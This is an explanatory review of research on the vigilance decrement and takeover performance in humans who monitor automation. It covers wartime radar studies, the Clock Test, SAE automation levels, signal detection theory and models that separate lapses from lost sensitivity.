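# Vigilance decrement and takeover performance in human monitors of automation

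## What a human monitor of automation has to do

A backup operator watches an automated system and must step in when it fails. People who watch for rare events miss more of them, or respond more slowly, as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. When the automation does fail, the backup operator needs time to resume control and may handle the system badly at first. Researchers on automated driving study this problem as takeover performance, meaning how soon people take over and how safely they drive afterward.

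Research on the vigilance decrement began during the Second World War, with British airborne radar. Observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their scopes for the small blips that marked German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they were on watch, and the submarines went on to attack Allied shipping, according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a researcher at Cambridge, to study the problem. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the field, dates the commission to 1943. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes the aim as finding the best shift length for a radar operator. Mackworth built a laboratory imitation of the task and saw detection fall within the first half hour. Few people could read about such work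 at the time, because most detailed accounts of the Cambridge group's wartime research existed only as unpublished reports, as the MRC Applied Psychology Unit's *Progress Report* (1946) notes. Mackworth's own account appeared in 1948.

The radar observer's task ended when he reported an echo. A backup operator today must also take over a machine that has just gone wrong, which is the harder part of the job.

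### From controlling to supervising

By 1956 Mackworth had concluded that people were becoming monitors of complex equipment in industry and the armed services. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit* record the accompanying view that the need for research on manual skills was disappearing. In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan described the same change as a shift from active to supervisory control.

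A pilot flying by hand constantly makes small corrections. With the autopilot engaged, the pilot sets a course and an altitude and checks that the aircraft keeps to them. In a process plant, an operator who used to bring the output to a new level by hand now watches a controller do it and intervenes when the process behaves abnormally. In a car with partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes such a car in stop-and-go traffic with a faulty brake caliper. The car pulls slightly to the left whenever it brakes, and the driver has to notice this and either correct the steering or switch the feature off.

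In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that supervising an automatic system is not lighter work than controlling a process by hand. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must check that the system works and take over, or call somebody more experienced, when it does not. Operators who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they are using, know what state the process is in, and keep their skills in practice. They lose these advantages when the control is automated, although they need them when the automation fails. The paper draws mostly on process plants, with some aviation, and contains few figures, so it is a good guide to where trouble should appear but not to how much.

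### The five links

A backup operator must notice the failure, understand it, choose an action, act in time and restore stable control. SAE International describes a case in which a person does all five successfully after a tyre bursts while the car is driving itself. The person in the driver's seat feels the car handling badly, realises that something has broken, decides to stop, takes the wheel, and brings the car to rest on the nearest shoulder with the hazard lamps flashing. A burst tyre is fairly easy to notice, but many failures are harder to detect.

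Noticing a fault is hard partly because automation can hide it. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller compensates for a drifting variable, so the drift may become visible only when it is already beyond control. Making operators keep a written log is an old remedy, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Mackworth's observers caught fewer signals as the watch went on but still caught some, so Bainbridge overstated the problem when she called it impossible for even a highly motivated person to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She proposed an automatic alarm, but recognized that somebody would still have to notice when the alarm was broken.

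To understand a process, operators need a picture of its current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Backup operators who have to act quickly don't have this time, so they act on whatever they can gather at a glance.

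The monitor then has to choose an action. People recall knowledge easily when they use it often, but a backup operator for reliable automation rarely uses it. Written procedures help with foreseen failures, but the operator has to fill the gaps. The options also depend on the system. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically, which removes the need for a human choice. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, so the crew or the automation must stabilise it. A car can stop, but stopping in a live traffic lane is unsafe.

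The time available to act depends on the process. Some plants can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. In a pressurised-water reactor, certain failures develop within seconds, and Bainbridge accepted only a reliable automatic response for these. She wrote that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When failures develop at an intermediate speed, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they can perform them without thinking.

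Mackworth's unit misjudged the future of the last link, manual control, because the operator needs manual skill again as soon as the automation stops. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new level quickly and smoothly with very few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how strongly to act and when, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform almost like a novice after taking over. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether a swing in the output comes from the original fault or from the last correction. The process is probably already behaving abnormally too, since otherwise there would have been no takeover.

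A failure at any one link defeats the backup, whatever the quality of the others. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the operator notices a failure, *p*₂ the probability that the operator understands it after noticing it, and so on, each conditional on success so far. The probability that the backup works is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If every link had a value of 0.9, an invented figure, *P* would be about 0.59. An operator who notices half of all failures rescues only half, even if they handle those perfectly. The links also share a time budget, which runs from the critical event until the collision or the system's limit. A ten-second budget is ample if the driver notices the hazard in the first second, but leaves very little time if the driver notices it in the eighth. So neither a high detection score in a monitoring experiment nor a quick reaction in a driving simulator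 is enough to show that a human backup will work.

### Watching, and waiting for an alert

A human backup can have either of two jobs, which make different demands but which discussions often treat as one. The first is to watch the automation continuously and notice failures without an alert. The second is to respond when an alert comes, and the person may do something else until then. SAE International's levels of driving automation put the boundary between the two jobs between Level 2 and Level 3.

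At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed, but it cannot recognise or respond to every event on the road. The driver therefore has to keep detecting objects and events and supervise the system throughout. The driver may get no warning of a hazard, because the system may not have detected it.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task within the conditions it was designed for, and the person in the driver's seat need not supervise. When the system detects a fault in itself or is about to leave those conditions, it issues an alert, which the research literature usually calls a takeover request and SAE International calls a "request to intervene". It should then be able to keep driving for at least several seconds while the person resumes control. Level 3 requires the user to be receptive, which SAE International distinguishes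 from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm. People can become aware of the alarm without having watched it. A receptive user should also respond to an evident breakdown, such as a burst tyre or a broken suspension part, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

A car's automation level does not always show which of the two jobs a person has, because manufacturers assign levels according to design intent. A prototype intended for Level 4, where the finished product needs no human backup, counts as Level 4 even while a test driver must supervise it and intervene. That test driver does the same continuous watching as the owner of a Level 2 car. Similarly, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, in SAE International's terms, the "fallback-ready user". Only experiments and field data can show whether real people can fill that role.

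The evidence divides in roughly the same way. Vigilance experiments apply to continuous watching, because participants look or listen for rare signals over a long period without being alerted to them. Most of these experiments end with a key press, so they help estimate noticing but provide little evidence about the other four links. Takeover experiments with a request apply to waiting for an alert. Drivers in these experiments rely mostly on the alert to notice that they must act, and researchers measure how long they take to resume control and how well they drive afterwards. Judging a Level 2 driver or a test driver requires both kinds of evidence, and the most direct evidence comes from the smaller set of experiments in which the automation fails without any alert.

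Such silent failures are also a problem for conditional automation, because the system can request a takeover only if it detects that it is in difficulty. If it does not, the user gets no alert and, having been allowed to look elsewhere, is probably not watching either. Bainbridge's question about who notices the broken alarm applies here almost unchanged. Operators in control rooms and cockpits do both jobs, since they respond to alarms and are also responsible for catching faults that no alarm covers.

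### What "vigilance" means

Researchers do not agree on how to use the word "vigilance". Mackworth defined it in 1948 as a psychological readiness to perceive and respond, which need not be conscious. *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats vigilance and sustained attention as the same ability to stay focused and alert to stimuli for long periods. Neurophysiologists often use the word to mean a state on the scale between sleep and over-excitement, and psychiatrists use "hypervigilance" to describe patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who perceive harmless things as threats.

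*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* defines vigilance narrowly, as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli, and this is the most useful definition for judging a backup operator. The review separates vigilance from arousal, the bodily state of being awake and reactive, which can be too high or too low for good performance. It also separates vigilance from alertness, the psychological readiness that arousal supports, which changes slowly over the day and can rise briefly after a cue. (The reviewers note that Mackworth's 1948 definition of vigilance fits alertness better than it fits vigilance as they define it.) Vigilance, unlike arousal and alertness, is directed at something in particular, so a driver absorbed in a phone can be wide awake and ready to react but have no vigilance towards the road. On these definitions, continuous watching needs vigilance,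 whereas a takeover request works first by suddenly raising alertness, after which the driver still has to find out what is happening outside the car.

Sustained attention is harder to separate from vigilance, because it is also directed at something and lasts over time. The reviewers distinguish the two by intensity. A long, straight, nearly empty highway requires vigilance, while city traffic at rush hour requires sustained attention. This is a difference of degree, and a single trip with partial automation can alternate between the two. Shalev instead distinguishes them by duration, using "vigilance" for declines that develop within an hour and "sustained attention" for those that appear within minutes, and considers it an open question whether they are the same phenomenon. Many laboratories now use difficult tasks that reduce attention within a few minutes. If the two declines have different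 causes, results from those tasks may not apply to a person who sits for hours beside a machine that almost never fails.

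## How fast detection falls during a watch

### The Clock Test

Mackworth's Clock Test reduced the radar operator's job to watching one pointer. The black, six-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step every second. The signal was an occasional double jump, two steps at once, which observers reported by pressing a key, as Broadbent describes in *Perception and Communication* (1958). A watch lasted two hours, and each observer worked alone, as an airborne radar operator would. Arrabito, Abel and Lam, in *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, give twelve double jumps per half hour, at intervals from 45 seconds to ten minutes. That makes 48 signals among 7,200 movements, or one in 150. Shalev gives twelve signals in 20 minutes. Both figures can be right if the ten-minute gap came at the end of each half-hour set.

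Observers did considerably better in the first half hour than in any later one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the loss at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the watch. The chapter does not specify whether this means ten percentage points or a tenth of the starting level. The difference is small for good observers. Someone who starts by catching 85 percent of signals would fall to 75 percent on the first reading and 76.5 percent on the second. The difference is larger for someone who starts at 50 percent and would fall to either 40 or 45 percent.

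Other laboratories found losses of ten percentage points or more. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reprints three curves from different laboratories, all for displays with about 30 signals an hour where observers knew where a signal would appear. Detection falls from near 85 percent to about 75 in one curve, and from roughly 67 and 72 percent to slightly above 50 in the other two.

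Mackworth also found this decline with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task in which observers had to pick out rare long bursts from a regular series of tones. According to Broadbent, the Royal Air Force found a similar rapid drop when it compared its records of submarine detections with how long each operator had been on watch.

### The usual time course

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, tried to find a common curve for the whole literature. He collected 37 studies in which people watched a small area for one kind of simple visual signal. When he plotted all the detection percentages against time on watch, the points showed almost no trend. Sorting the studies by signal rate, event rate or signal duration did not help much. A pattern appeared only when he grouped them by how well the observers had detected signals at the start.

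Within these groups, detection usually fell quickly and then levelled off. The average loss was ten percentage points, with half of it in the first 15 minutes, nearly all of it by 35 minutes, and the rest within the hour. Teichner's later paper on the same subject (1974) is the usual reference for the time course. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites it for the finding that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

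The timing of the decline is probably more reliable than its ten-point size. Detection fell by more than ten points in about as many experiments as it fell by less. Teichner also smoothed his curves by assuming that they all had the same shape. Before this smoothing, detection in the group that started above 90 percent was falling toward about 70 percent, while detection in the group that started in the thirties did not fall at all.

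His starting levels are also unreliable, as he admitted. Few researchers had properly tested their observers before the watch, so he took the best score that each study reported in the first half hour. The best of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one, which exaggerates the later loss. But many researchers averaged their results over 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which blurs the period when detection falls fastest.

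The larger losses mostly came from displays that kept observers' eyes active, such as a moving pointer, several discs to inspect in turn, or flashing lights. Teichner's general curves exclude one such device, a clock hand that swept round continuously and paused briefly as the signal, because its losses were usually much greater. He thought that displays that keep the eyes active were probably closer to practical jobs than a steady light that occasionally changes. If so, a loss of ten points is too low an estimate for many jobs. But he could find only two acceptable sets of data from simulated radar, and neither showed any decline. In one of them, observers initially detected fewer than 40 percent of the signals, so there was little room for a decline.

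### What makes the decline steeper or shallower

Event rate probably has the strongest influence. In 1964 Jerison and Pickett showed that people watching a visual display detect fewer signals when it presents more events per minute. Detection also tends to decline more steeply over the watch. Loeb and Binford, among others, found that detection still got worse as the event rate rose when they added signals in proportion, so the effect is not only due to extra non-signals making each event less likely to be a signal.

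A slow, regular display lets people rest. At five events a minute, an observer who has learned the rhythm can look away for most of the 12 seconds between events. At 30 a minute, the gap is only two seconds. Scerbo and colleagues prevented these rests by presenting the events at irregular times, and performance fell.

Event rate is hard to apply to a scene that changes continuously. Teichner considered a clock hand that sweeps round once a second and pauses three times a minute, and concluded that the signal probability depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. The view through a windscreen poses the same problem. An assessor can say that a city street has more to inspect than an empty motorway, but can't measure an event rate for either and look up the matching curve.

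Irregular signals can produce a decline where regular ones do not. In 1956, Baker gave people a simulated radar screen with a signal roughly every two minutes. They did not miss more signals over time, although contacts under their chairs recorded increasing fidgeting. When Baker switched to the timing of the Clock Test, which included some very long gaps, the results almost exactly matched those of the Clock Test. This may not hold for every display. In *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (1963), Adams found that unpredictable timing did not steepen the decline on complex displays where the signals stayed visible.

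Detection falls more during a watch when signals are hard to notice. On Mackworth's simulated radar, detection of a dim echo fell sharply, while detection of a bright one hardly declined. Fraser projected a series of circles and asked people to report the occasional one of a different size, and detection declined more when the difference was small. When Corcoran and colleagues turned up the volume halfway through a listening task, people detected more signals for the rest of the session.

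The duration of a signal matters in much the same way. Detection declined when each of Fraser's circles stayed on the screen for one second, but not when it stayed for more than two. Baker later varied how long a sweeping clock hand paused. Pauses of 0.8 seconds produced little decline, and pauses of 0.6 seconds not much more until the end of the watch, but shorter pauses produced very large declines. In Broadbent's own test, people watched twenty dials, and a dangerous reading stayed until somebody responded. They took no longer to respond at the end of the session than at the beginning.

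Studies disagree about whether signal strength and duration affect the decline in detection. In 1956 Adams varied both and found that they changed the overall level of detection but had no significant effect on the decline. Broadbent suspected that the experiment was too insensitive to detect such an effect, because Adams had put different people in each condition and people differ greatly in how much they decline. His objection is reasonable, but Adams's result does show that the effect on the overall level is easier to find than the effect on the decline.

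A long signal helps less when the observer doesn't know where to look. The echoes on Mackworth's radar screen lasted four seconds, which should have been long enough to notice them, but detection still declined. Broadbent attributed this to the many places where an echo could appear, since an observer could look at each one for only part of the time. People also favour some places over others. Baker's observers saw more signals near the middle of the radar's sweep line than at its ends, and in other experiments people concentrated on the parts of a display where signals were most likely. An unusual fault in a part of the display that people neglect is therefore likely to be missed even at the start of a watch.

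People generally detect sounds better than visual signals and maintain their performance longer, partly because a sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere. Arrabito and colleagues report that when Szalma and colleagues made a listening task and a watching task equally difficult, performance fell in both, but listeners still did better. Hatfield and Loeb raised visual detection to the level of hearing by using a display that people could not avoid by looking away. Performance can also be steady but poor. Elliott's listeners in the 1950s showed no decline over a session, even when they were allowed to read or write, but they needed far louder sounds than people who are expecting a signal.

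### Several displays at once

Most backup operators watch more than one thing, and experiments on monitoring several sources seem to contradict each other. In a study published in 1963, Jerison had observers monitor three displays at once. Detection declined from the first signal onward, whereas it usually holds steady for five or ten minutes before falling. Adams and his colleagues, who used between 6 and 36 sources over several hours, found little or no decline.

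The two groups measured different things. In one of Adams's tasks, people watched a 22-inch screen for three hours. It showed six slowly moving aircraft symbols, each marked with the letter G, and the signal was a change from G to F that lasted 20 seconds. Practically nobody missed it under any of the conditions, so Adams measured how long people took to respond. Their responses became slightly but reliably slower, but this could not have shown up as missed signals unless people had slowed by many seconds. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes the absolute level of detection in the experiments with many sources as far from perfect, based on missed signals, but that cannot be true of this task.

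Adams also listed a 1957 report by Jerison and Wallis among the earlier studies of complex tasks that had found no decline. The Online Books Page lists that report as *One-clock and three-clock monitoring*, so it concerned much the same situation in which Jerison later described an immediate decline. Both descriptions could be accurate. If detection drops within the first few signals and then stays low, a graph of half-hour averages is flat, although the observers are doing badly throughout.

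Adams concluded that the decline probably mattered little in practice for most systems. This holds when the signal persists and the monitor has plenty of time to respond, but not for a driver who watches the road, the mirrors and the instruments for something that may be visible for a second.

Making the task harder has no consistent effect either. People listening to digits spoken once a second showed little decline when they had to report three identical digits in a row, but they did decline when they had to report an odd digit, then an even one, then another odd one. Yet Warm and colleagues found that some extra mental demand could reduce the decline, and Loeb and colleagues found that this benefit disappeared once the demand rose above a fairly low level. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews found that merely keeping the hands busy did not help. They had Clock Test observers press a second key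 for every ordinary jump, and detection fell as before.

### Two short tests that measure something else

The Psychomotor Vigilance Task (PVT), widely used in sleep research, and the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) are two common short tests. In the PVT, a person presses a button as soon as a visual stimulus appears, usually after an unpredictable wait of two to ten seconds. In the SART, a person sees digits in quick succession and presses a key for every digit except one, usually the 3. The standard versions of both tests differ from the Clock Test in almost every respect that affects detection.

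| | Clock Test | PVT | SART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 10 minutes | a little over 4 minutes |
| Events per minute | 60 | about 9 | about 52 |
| Share of events that are critical | 1 in 150 | all | 1 in 9 |
| Correct response to a critical event | press | press | do not press |
| Main measure | missed signals | slow responses | wrong presses |

Every event in the PVT is a signal, so people never have to tell signals from non-signals. The stimulus is also easy to see and normally stays until the person responds. The test therefore mostly measures alertness, meaning how quickly people react to something obvious and how often they are very slow. Researchers usually count any response slower than half a second as a "lapse", even if the person never stopped paying attention completely. A good PVT score is some evidence that a person would react promptly to a takeover request, but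 little evidence that they would notice a faint, unannounced fault.

In the SART, pressing is the habitual response, and people must withhold it when a rare digit appears. A person who stopped responding altogether would make no wrong presses in the SART but would miss every signal in the Clock Test. People can also avoid errors in the SART by responding more slowly, which gives them more time to recognise the digit. The SART fits an operator who confirms a series of routine prompts and must occasionally refuse one better than it fits an operator who sits and watches. Neither test shows how detection declines hour by hour, and a percentage drop over ten minutes in either test cannot substitute for Teichner's curve.

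### Choosing a curve for a particular job

No published curve gives the starting level for a new job, so the assessor has to measure it, preferably with the real display and signal and with people who don't know when the signal is coming. Elliott's results with listeners show how much a test can overstate detection when people are alerted to the signal. The people tested should also have as much practice as the real operators. Participants in vigilance experiments typically got only a short practice period, and Teichner cites two studies in which practice considerably reduced the share of missed signals. He also suspected, from sitting through such experiments himself, that motivation falls with every repeated session, so a long series of tests may understate what a fresh operator can do.

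An assessor can estimate the decline from the experiment that most resembles the job. For a brief visual signal that appears at irregular times in a known place, a central estimate is a loss of ten points by 35 minutes, and a pessimistic one is 20 points. The loss may exceed 20 points if the operator has to follow continuous movement and the signal lasts less than half a second. For a fault that stays on the display until somebody responds, the assessor needs a curve of response times to compare with the time budget. If the operator has several sources to watch, it is safer to assume that detection is at its low level from the first minute. In most of these experiments, signals came many times an hour, far more often than reliable automation fails.

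Suppose that a fresh operator detects 85 percent of signals, and that detection falls by five points in the first 15 minutes and another five by minute 35, then stays level. Over a two-hour watch, the operator misses about 24 percent of signals. The initial miss rate accounts for 15 of those 24 points, and the decline adds about nine. Shorter watches or rest breaks can recover some of the nine, but reducing the 15 requires a signal that is easier to detect, better training or a different operator. If the same operator started at 60 percent and lost the same ten points, the average miss rate would be about 49 percent, and even a rest schedule that prevented the decline entirely would leave it at 40 percent.

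## Whether missed signals reflect lost sensitivity, caution or lapses

A monitor's hit rate may fall from 85 to 70 percent because the monitor has become worse at telling signals from non-signals, more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or inattentive for part of the time. The hit rate alone can't distinguish these causes, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that vigilance researchers still rely on it too much. Signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets put forward in 1954, separates sensitivity from caution by counting false alarms as well as hits, but lapses are harder to identify.

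### Signal detection theory

The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. The amount varies, partly because the events differ and partly because people's senses and judgement are noisy. Signals give more evidence on average, but some non-signals give more than some signals do. The observer sets a cut-off and reports every event whose evidence exceeds it.

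In the simplest version, the evidence from signals and the evidence from non-signals form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. A c of zero favours neither answer, and a positive c means that the observer is cautious about reporting. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

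d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.05) is about −1.64, because 5 percent of the curve lies below that point.

Suppose that a monitor starts a watch with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and that the hit rate later falls to 0.70. These invented figures are compatible with several explanations, depending on the later false-alarm rate:

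| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, with fewer false alarms | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, with as many false alarms | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Later, inattentive 18 percent of the time | 0.70 | 0.041 | 2.26 | 0.61 |

If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.02, d′ hardly changed and the monitor mainly became more cautious. If it stayed at 0.05, sensitivity seems to have fallen. The criterion c also rises in that case, even though the monitor requires as much evidence as before, but only because c is measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal distributions, which has moved.

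The last row describes a monitor who responds to nothing 18 percent of the time but otherwise performs as well as at the start. Hits and false alarms both fall by 18 percent, so the formulas indicate a loss of sensitivity and an increase in caution, although neither has occurred.

### Early experiments with opposite results

Before the 1960s, most vigilance researchers treated false alarms as guesses and used them, if at all, to adjust the hit rate. At a symposium in 1961, Broadbent suggested that detection falls during a watch because observers shift their cut-off for reporting a signal. He and Margaret Gregory published their experiments in 1963 and concluded that observers became more cautious over time without losing sensitivity. But the hit rate did not fall in their study, so the study is poor evidence about what causes a fall.

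In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported the opposite. Their observers watched for brief pauses in a sweeping clock hand. Most versions of the task produced many false alarms, and d′ fell as the watch went on. It also fell when observers had to choose which of several alternatives contained the signal. Caution can't lower a forced-choice score, because observers have to pick something, so this result is stronger evidence than Broadbent and Gregory's. Lapses could still have lowered the score.

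In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory showed observers a flash every 3.5 seconds and asked whether it was brighter than usual and whether they were sure. Again they found no fall in d′. They suggested that sensitivity falls only when the senses have to make difficult adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* rejects this explanation because Mackworth and Taylor had found that sensitivity fell on both easy and hard versions, with d′ ranging from 3 down to 1. Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

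Jane Mackworth's later experiments suggested that loss of sensitivity depends on the display. With flashes of light, d′ fell when non-signals came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared a continuously moving clock with the jumping pointer of the original Clock Test, the best-known vigilance task, and d′ fell only with the continuous clock. After reviewing about 30 further studies, Swets concluded in 1977 that observers consistently became stricter about reporting signals over time, and that this often explained the whole fall in detection. When d′ did fall significantly, it fell by about 20 percent.

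### Fast displays and remembered standards

Raja Parasuraman proposed a rule for when sensitivity (d′) falls. In the studies he reviewed, it fell only when events came at least every 2.5 seconds and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, and even under those conditions it did not always fall.

Parasuraman tested the rule in 1979 with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute over three 15-minute periods. In one task, every sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a burst that also contained a tone, so listeners could judge each sound by itself. In the other, every sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. Listeners rated their confidence after each sound, which allowed him to estimate sensitivity from several cut-offs instead of one.

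Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, as they would if listeners grew more cautious. Sensitivity fell only when listeners judged loudness at 30 sounds a minute. A second experiment, with pairs of flashing lights, also gave evidence that memory matters. Sensitivity fell when the signal was both lights dimming, which observers could notice only by remembering the usual brightness, but not when one light dimmed and they could compare it with the other.

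In 1995, See and colleagues tested the rule on a larger scale with a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions, with an average effect size of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. See and colleagues divided each fall in d′ by a measure of the statistical error in that experiment, so 0.73 is not the average fall in d′ itself. An assessor also can't convert these effect sizes into a number of missed signals.

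The results only partly fitted Parasuraman's rule. The table of averages reprinted in *The vigilance decrement* gives an effect of 0.72 for fast sensory tasks that relied on memory, but 0.91 for slow sensory tasks that did not, where the rule predicts no loss. The 0.91 comes from only seven conditions, so it may be too high. Speed did matter for sensory tasks that relied on memory, for which See and colleagues' statistical model predicted an effect near zero at the slowest event rates and about 1.0 at the fastest.

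### Too few false alarms

Calculating d′ requires counting false alarms, and many monitors make almost none. Suppose a monitor detects 85 percent of signals and falsely reports one non-signal in a thousand. The monitor then becomes more cautious while sensitivity stays the same, and the hit rate falls to 70 percent. According to signal detection theory, false alarms should fall to about one in 6,000 non-signals. But if each period has only 100 non-signals, the monitor will probably make no false alarms in either period.

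d′ has no finite value when the false-alarm rate is zero, so researchers replace the zero with a small number. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) used 0.01. With that substitution, the invented monitor's d′ appears to fall from 3.36 to 2.85, although only the monitor's caution has changed.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that this problem could explain the apparent loss of sensitivity in many modern vigilance tasks. They showed people a stream of words for 12 minutes and asked them to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For another, they also included lures, the names of animals without four legs, which appeared as often as the signals. The lures led to more false alarms.

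When Thomson and colleagues analysed all the words together, both groups appeared to lose sensitivity and become more cautious. When they compared only the signals with the lures, people still became more cautious but did not lose sensitivity.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected to the analysis. The experiment had three kinds of word, but the usual formulas assume two. An observer might use one cut-off to separate objects from animals and another to separate lures from signals, and sensitivity could change for any of the three pairs of categories. They added that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of both caution and sensitivity. Finally, participants had done the task online, wherever they liked.

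The objection about three categories is sound, so the lure experiment can't rule out every loss of sensitivity. But lures are the non-signals that people most easily confuse with signals, so a general loss of sensitivity should have shown up there. The objection to online testing is now much weaker. Two of the critics gave the same task to 130 people in a laboratory (Hancock and Szalma, 2019, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*). They replicated Thomson's results when they used corrected measures and measures that do not assume bell curves.

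Luna and colleagues' large 2021 comparison of online and laboratory testing also supports Thomson's argument. Sensitivity appeared to fall overall, but only because of people whose false-alarm rate was already close to zero. It did not fall among those who started with a relatively high rate.

In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) proposed a different task to avoid the problem. People watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on the screen slightly longer than the rest, for example 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800. Detection falls within about three minutes, so researchers can measure the decline several times in one session. Few people make false alarms on the standard version, but Skinner and Giesbrecht suggested using instructions, rewards or more frequent signals to encourage more false alarms.

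### Separating lapses from lost sensitivity

Jerison and Pickett pointed out in 1963 that observers might miss signals because they had stopped attending to the display. The usual analysis cannot separate these lapses from lost sensitivity or caution, even when observers make more false alarms, because it uses only two measurements, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. An observer who lapses has at least four unknown properties: sensitivity, a cut-off for reporting a signal, a lapse rate, and a tendency to guess "signal" or "no signal" during a lapse.

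McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, got round this by using signals of many strengths. They plotted how often people reported a signal at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used a model of the same kind, which in simplified notation is

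P(report) = (1 − λ) Φ((x − k) / τ) + λg

Here x is the strength of the event, k is the cut-off and τ is the noise in the observer's judgement. The lapse rate is λ, and g is the chance that the observer reports a signal during a lapse. The function Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion.

Each property changes the curve in a different way. A more cautious observer has a higher k, which moves the curve toward stronger signals. A less sensitive observer has a higher τ, which makes the curve less steep. An observer who lapses more often, and rarely guesses "signal" when lapsing, misses some signals however strong they are, so the top of the curve drops.

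McCarley and Yamani compared the beginning and end of a watch for 99 young adults and found evidence of more caution, more lapses and lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022), a commentary published the next year, applied the same method to existing data from 553 people on a different task. It reported clear increases in caution and lapses but no clear change in sensitivity. Its explanation, which was close to Parasuraman's rule, was that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember a standard, and their memory of it may have become less exact even if their eyesight had not changed.

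Later studies by McCarley, Yamani and their colleagues mostly support the commentary. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021) reports an online repeat of the experiment that found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of more caution, and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication in which caution and lapses again explained most of the decline.

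The most direct test is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, in which 356 people judged whether the gap between two small marks exceeded a set size. The marks appeared in moving visual noise 40 times a minute, and people had to judge each gap against a fixed standard. The researchers found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even though such a fast and demanding task should have been the kind most likely to produce one. They also reanalysed an earlier study and concluded that its apparent loss came from fitting the wrong model.

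The hit rate can also stay nearly steady while lapses increase, if judgement becomes less noisy at the same time. In the study by Gyles and colleagues, 180 people looked at sets of four numbers and judged whether each set came from a range that indicated malicious activity on a computer network. Over 12 minutes, their estimated lapse rate rose from 5 to 7 percent, but their judgement became less noisy. The hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could easily have been due to chance.

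Skinner's group got different results from two versions of the task with longer and shorter images. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people responded only to the longer images and became both less sensitive and more cautious. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people classified every image as short or long, so a missing answer revealed a lapse. They became more cautious and more often failed to answer, but their sensitivity did not fall significantly, and the missing answers did not explain the increase in caution.

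Unrecorded lapses could explain the apparent loss of sensitivity in the 2025 experiment, but so could the faster pace of images, which came at roughly 70 a minute against 36.

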